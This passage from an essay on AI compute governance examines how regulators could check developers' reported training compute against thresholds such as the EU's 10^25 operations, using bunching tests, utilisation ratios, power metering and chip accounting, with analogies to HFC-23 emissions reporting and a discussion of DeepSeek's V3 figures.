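Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. If the developer cuts the training data to 16 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9.6 × 10²⁴. Doing this to avoid the extra duties, and reporting the total accurately, is strategic operation, much like a plant shutting down when it reaches its cap. It would be false reporting if the developer trained on 17 trillion tokens and claimed 16 trillion.

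The rules also let a developer act strategically to keep its reported training compute down without a smaller training run. It can publish its synthetic data, or distil a large model into a smaller one and leave out the compute used to train the large model. It can also run a model for longer on each answer after release, which improves the results without adding to training compute.

Some simpler ways around the threshold do not work. If a developer trains two models separately and merges their parameters, it has to count the compute used for both. If it releases a model just below 10²⁵ and then continues training it, the later compute counts towards the same total.

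A frontier developer that deliberately trained smaller models to stay below a fixed threshold would soon fall far behind. O'Gara and colleagues cite data showing that the compute in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, a rate at which it increases tenfold in about 20 months. Deliberately staying below the threshold seems more likely among smaller developers, or for the smaller models that large companies also sell.

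The 30% margin creates a grey area between strategic operation and false reporting. Suppose a developer has several defensible estimates, from 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, and reports the lowest because it is below the threshold. Even if the highest is correct, the lowest is within the permitted error. But under the guidelines, the estimate should reflect the provider's best judgement, and a number chosen for its legal effect does not. The developer is acting like a plant operator who takes several purity readings and reports the most profitable one. Proving that the developer chose its estimate this way would be hard without its internal calculations.

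### The dispute over DeepSeek

The best-known argument over a developer's figures was about what they covered. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. It put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators treated that figure as the full cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

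In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American firm Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips that it could not discuss because of US export controls. Even if true, this would not contradict DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, because a company can own many more chips than it uses for one model. DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 chips for V3, which would take about 57 days to reach that total.

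The published details are consistent with each other. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU threshold. The reported chip-hours would produce that total if the chips ran at about 33% of their 16-bit peak, which is plausible. The claim is therefore credible but unverified, because DeepSeek supplied all of the numbers.

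## Which of these tests could work on compute reports

Analysts of the HCFC-22 plants had to start from self-reported numbers, as does anyone checking DeepSeek's figures. They made progress by comparing those numbers with a cap, the plant's own past figures, a period without credits, or atmospheric measurements. Each comparison has a counterpart for training compute. The pairings in the table and the worked examples below do not come from published work, though many of the examples use published figures.

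| HFC-23 evidence | Compute counterpart | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output that stops at the production cap | Too many models just below a threshold | Compute totals for models on both sides of the threshold |
| Waste ratios just above the cut-off | Utilisation worked out from the developer's own figures | Parameters, tokens, chip type and chip-hours for each run |
| Ratios that change when the credits stop | Models before and after a rule, or developers inside and outside it | Comparable totals from before the rule |
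| Air samples | Power meters and counts of chips | Access to data centres and a record of all declared work |

### Models just below a threshold

A developer that wants to avoid a rule will try to finish just below its threshold. With few models, the simplest bunching test is to count those in a narrow band below the line and ask how often chance would put that many there. Suppose that, without the rule, 5% of models would fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Twenty models would then give one in the band on average, and the probability of four or more would be

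P(4 or more) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.6%

Here *k* runs from 0 to 3, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* models from 20. Chance alone would put three or more models in the band about 7.5% of the time, so it would take four to make the result hard to attribute to chance.

The test can detect a smaller excess when there are more models. With 20 models, four (20%) must fall in the band for the result to be significant at the 5% level, but with 200 models, only 16 (8%) must. There may eventually be enough models for the test, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

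Limited capacity was the main rival explanation at the HCFC-22 plants. It is less of a concern for compute reports, because a compute threshold does not depend on how many chips a particular developer owns.

Bunching below a legal threshold could still have an innocent explanation. Developers may plan in round numbers, or rent clusters of a standard size for a standard time. An analyst could check by repeating the count below compute levels with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵. If models bunch below those too, the rule is probably not the cause.

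Developers can also improve a model by letting it use more compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much compute per answer. This could explain why a very capable model is below a threshold, but it would not explain a narrow peak just under the threshold, since models improved this way could have any amount of training compute.

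### What the public data can show

No one seems to have published a bunching test of training compute. The obvious data source is the research group Epoch AI, which by mid-2025 had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It gives a compute figure for 25 of them, and six of those are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵. These six form a cluster just above the EU's threshold, but a developer avoiding the EU's rules would want to be below it. Epoch's list leaves out models below the threshold, so it can't show whether there is a larger cluster there. All of the listed models also date from before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025.

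One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is above the threshold only because of an assumption. Inflection AI said that the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed it at 10²⁵, because it outperformed Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute. In a bunching test, that assumption would move the model out of the suspicious band. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

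Many of the estimates have margins of error much wider than the band. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵, on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

Even with good estimates, an analyst would miss most bunching. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, gives figures labeled "Confident" a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. Suppose that four of 20 models used 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, each of their estimates has about a 13% chance of falling between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Including other models whose estimates fall in that band by mistake, an analyst would expect to count about 1.3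 models there, compared with one if nobody had avoided the threshold.

Developers' own figures would work much better. The duty to notify depends on the provider's own estimate, so the EU's 30% margin of error would not blur these figures in the same way. A provider avoiding the threshold would put its estimate just below it, whatever the true total was.

However, the European Commission receives notifications only for models above the threshold. It could check whether unusually few models fall just above it, as should happen if developers are stopping just short. To see a cluster just below the threshold, the Commission would have to request documentation for smaller models. Either pattern would suggest that developers were responding to the rule, but neither would show whether they had kept their compute below the threshold or falsely reported doing so.

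### Working out utilisation

A developer that publishes its parameters, tokens and chip-hours has given two routes to the same total. Dividing one by the other gives the utilisation that the run must have achieved:

U = (6 × parameters × tokens) / (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to calculate utilisation for a model built by the Italian company Engineering Group. The model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took 4.5 × 10²² operations. Pretraining, the main phase, took 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed the chips could have performed 2.64 × 10²³ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 17%.

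The reported pretraining total is 23% higher than the simple formula gives, though Ciarfaglia and colleagues report 21%. Some of the gap comes from rounding, because their table implies about 3.2 billion active parameters, which reduces the gap to 18%. The formula also leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. There is no sign of anything wrong, and the company had little reason to adjust the figures, since its total of 5.7 × 10²² is less than 1% of the EU threshold for systemic risk. Near the threshold, however, the same gap could separate an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ from one of 1.1 × 10²⁵.

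Chip counts and dates allow further checks. According to the same report, a later phase of training took about 12,000 chip-hours over 7 days on 64 chips, but 64 chips provide only 10,752 chip-hours in a week. The figures would agree if the phase lasted nearly eight days. Another phase took 2,000 chip-hours in about 20 hours on "up to" 512 chips, so on average only about 100 of them can have been in use. A regulator might ask about that, although the total would be only about 2% higher if all 512 had been running throughout.

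### How much a plausible ratio proves

The range of plausible utilisation is wide. Epoch AI's guide gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, which would make EngGPT2 look odd. But Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 18% for Beam, another recent sparse model, and Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% in a comparison of spending by Chinese developers. A fair comparison needs models of similar design on similar chips.

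Suppose any utilisation from 15% to 50% is believable. A developer that achieved 40% could leave out more than 60% of its operations before the calculated utilisation fell below 15%. A developer near a threshold needs to hide far less. If it trained on 17 trillion tokens and reported 16 trillion, the calculated utilisation would fall from 40% to 37.6%, which is still well within the believable range.

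The check fails completely if the developer changes both sides of the calculation. If it multiplies its tokens and its chip-hours by the same fraction *a*, the fraction cancels:

(6 × P × aD) / (a × chip-hours × 3,600 × H) = U

The ratio is unchanged, although the reported total is lower. A plant could likewise have understated its HCFC-22 and HFC-23 by the same percentage without changing its waste ratio.

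To detect this, the analyst needs at least one number that the developer does not control. Chip-hours are the best candidate, because many developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Those partners keep their own records of who used which chips and for how long. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with downloadable weights, but there is no comparable way to check the number of training tokens.

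Electricity use offers another check, because the EU's technical documentation must include energy consumption. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's guide, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads add about 8% in an efficient data centre, so a chip-hour should use no more than about 1.4 kilowatt-hours. If the electricity supplier's records showed 2 kilowatt-hours for every reported chip-hour and the chips did no other work, the developer must have used at least 45% more chip-hours than it reported. The check can only detect under-reporting, because chips often draw less than their maximum.

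Utilisation has no legal cut-off, so runs clustering just above a particular figure would not be suspicious. But a developer that estimates its compute from hardware has to choose a utilisation figure. If developers just below a compute threshold tended to choose lower figures than others with similar chips and models, that would suggest they chose them to stay below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, makes the ratio harder to interpret. Reflection AI's Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. The company then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7.1 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so this phase could have added as many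 as 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Even without an intermediate phase of training, Beam's total would exceed the EU threshold if the chips averaged more than about 10% of that peak. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report that their own utilisation in this kind of phase was well below 10%. Nothing suggests that Reflection AI misreported anything, but those figures alone are not enough to determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

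### Before and after a rule

Project 1105's waste ratio fell when its credits ran out and rose when they returned. A similar test would compare models from before and after a compute rule took effect. If developers respond to the rule, more of the later models should be just below the threshold.

Rapid growth makes this comparison unreliable. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier models' training compute grows 4.8 times a year. At that rate, a developer's largest run would grow from 8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks, and a developer whose best model used 5 × 10²⁴ operations one year would use 2.4 × 10²⁵ the next. The number of models just below any threshold would rise and then fall as the industry passed it, even if nobody knew the threshold existed.

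The end of the American rule on reporting runs above 10²⁶ operations shows how such a comparison can mislead. According to Epoch AI, the first model above that size appeared in February 2025, a month after the rule ended. But large runs take months to prepare and complete, so most of the work on that model must have happened while the rule was still in force. The timing therefore doesn't show that the rule had been holding developers back.

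Comparing developers that a rule covers with others that it exempts could remove the growth they have in common. The estimate would be

Effect = (covered after − covered before) − (exempt after − exempt before)

where each term is the share of models in the band below the threshold. Suppose that the share rises from 5% to 15% among covered developers and from 5% to 8% among exempt ones. The estimated effect is 7 percentage points. With 40 models in each of the four groups, however, the 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so the data would also be consistent with no effect.

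A larger problem is finding a suitable exempt group. The EU's rules apply even to foreign developers if they offer a model there. California exempts developers with revenue under $500 million a year from its heavier duties, but these developers are unlikely to train many models near 10²⁶ operations. Chinese developers that do not sell abroad have less access to advanced chips, which alone could make their compute grow at a different rate.

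Two other comparisons avoid much of this difficulty. A regulator could compare what a developer told it about a model with what the same developer told investors, customers or readers of a technical report. All those figures describe one training run, so industry growth doesn't affect the comparison. The regulator would first have to check that the figures use the same definitions, such as whether the total includes synthetic data. If they do, and the regulator was given a lower figure than investors were, that would be strong evidence that at least one of the two figures was false.

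The regulator could also check whether reported compute shifts when it moves the threshold. Waste at three Russian plants jumped when their limits disappeared. If the Commission raised the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ and a cluster just below the old threshold moved to just below the new one, growth alone would not explain the shift. The Commission would need to record what developers had already planned, because a run that is under way when the threshold changes can't be a response to the change.

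### Measuring power from outside

Power meters are the nearest equivalent of the air-sampling stations, because a regulator could own and read them without relying on the developer's figures. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested on simulated data whether a meter could reveal a large training run. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips answering users' requests do not usually work in step, so their power use varies less regularly.

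The rhythm drifts during a run, for example when one slow component holds up all the others. The team therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They simulated five-minute power records of a data centre, 200 with a large training run and 200 in which the same share of the centre answered requests instead. They set the detector to raise false alarms on 1% of the records without a training run. It caught every training run when the rhythm was fairly steady and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% with a slight drift.

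Deliberate disguise lowers the detection rate.

A simple meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence over a whole day. This stricter test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

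The team has not yet tested the detector in a real data centre. Its simulated training is based on published measurements, but it built its own model of how chips answer requests and has not checked that model against real power records. Other work with a regular cycle, including some batches of requests, could also set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues do cite an experiment on real hardware, in which a probe on a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. However, that probe took millions of readings a second next to the chip, where the signal is much clearer than at a building's main supply.

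Even a perfect detector would show only when a cluster was training, not how much compute the training used. Those times could be checked against the dates in a developer's report. If a developer declared a 30-day run and the detector found 45 days of training, the developer would have to explain the difference. But the detector would not show which model the chips were training, or whether the extra days were a separate experiment.

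### Why energy is a loose measure of compute

It might seem possible to calculate the number of operations from the electricity a data centre uses. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham examine how closely this could work. The relationship is

Energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The overhead is the power that chips use when idle, plus the power for cooling and other equipment. The energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, so the amount of computation done with the same electricity could differ by a factor of nearly two.

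They express the uncertainty as the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the energy total, divided by the most the chips could compute in the same time in the declared number format. In the worst case, this ratio is 1.16. This is a cautious upper limit, but in tests on a real chip, two workloads with the same total energy still differed by as much as 41% of the chip's capacity.

A regulator can narrow the range by re-running the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy it needs, which lowers the limit to 0.34. Further assumptions about what any hidden work would look like lower it to 0.059. But the limit stays near 1 unless the regulator also knows how fast the original chips ran, and there is no reliable way to establish that yet.

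If the fractions measured on A100s also applied to 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, the energy total alone could not rule out 3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, three times the EU threshold. Re-running the declared work would reduce this to about 9 × 10²⁴, and the most favourable assumptions would reduce it to about 1.5 × 10²⁴. Even then, a developer that hid that much every 30 days could reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in seven months.

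### Accounting for the chips

Another test compares all the work that a developer declares with everything its known chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it as a register of what the chips have done. The developer would show that the register is accurate and that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a prohibited training run.

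In the simplest version, the inspector assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The inspector deliberately assumes a high utilisation, because a low assumption could let an efficient developer hide undeclared work in its spare chip time. But this can make an honest developer look suspicious. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s continuously for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, at 35% utilisation, and truthfully declares 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who assumes 50% would account for only 15.2 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, the other 6.4 million would be enough for another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU threshold.

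Baker and colleagues recognise this problem. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice for each type of work, and helping developers to reach it. Another of their options avoids the assumption by comparing patterns of power use over time. The inspector reruns the declared work on similar chips, records the pattern, and counts only the chip-hours at the original site that match it. They warn that faked patterns would undermine this approach too, and that researchers still need to find out how feasible faking would be.

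The register would have to cover more than finished models, because final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest goes on experiments and runs that never lead to a product. The EU lets developers leave failed experiments out of a model's total, but the register would have to include them, along with the chip time used to answer users. Otherwise, most of a developer's capacity would be unexplained even if its reports were accurate.

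The method also covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. Epoch AI publishes outside estimates of the capacity that developers use, but says some of them may change by 10 to 25% depending on whether it counts certain chips owned by partners. For a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s, 10% is 100,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Outside estimates are too imprecise to check a single run near the threshold. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, and track new ones through the supply chain.

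*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. These monitoring processors could jointly certify that a model used less than a stated amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. This would address falsified token counts and chip-hours, because the certificate would not depend on the developer's figures. But nobody has yet built a version secure enough to rely on, and existing chips would not have it.

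### The records a regulator would need

Most of these tests need a separate record for each training run. At a minimum, it would give:

- the total number of parameters and the number used for each token
- the number of tokens, including repeated and synthetic ones
- the type and number of chips, the chip-hours, and the start and end dates
- the utilisation, with a note of whether the developer measured or assumed it
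- the electricity used

A regulator would need records of runs below the threshold, because that is where a developer's runs would fall if it were avoiding the rule. The regulator might ask for records of all runs from a tenth of the threshold upwards. It would also need the supporting logs, and matching records from the cloud company or electricity supplier for at least a sample of runs. Without these, a developer could change several figures together and keep every ratio the same.

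The records would have to follow a common format. Developers now differ on whether to count repeated calculations, which alone can change a total by a third. They also round differently. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, asks for compute, training time and chip-hours to one significant figure. That shows the scale of a run, but 9.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.02 × 10²⁵ would both become 10²⁵. A bunching test needs at least two significant figures below the threshold and three just above it. Developers should also choose an estimation method before the run starts, so that they can't try several and report the most convenient result.

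Finally, the regulator would need several years of records from before the rule, to show how quickly each developer's compute was already growing and how much utilisation varied when nothing depended on it. The records should give the dates of each run and when the developer committed to its size, because a model released after the rule took effect may have finished training earlier. Ideally, the regulator would collect this history before deciding whether to use it to set obligations. Otherwise developers would have a reason to adjust their past figures, as owners of HCFC-22 plants did once they knew how the production cap worked.
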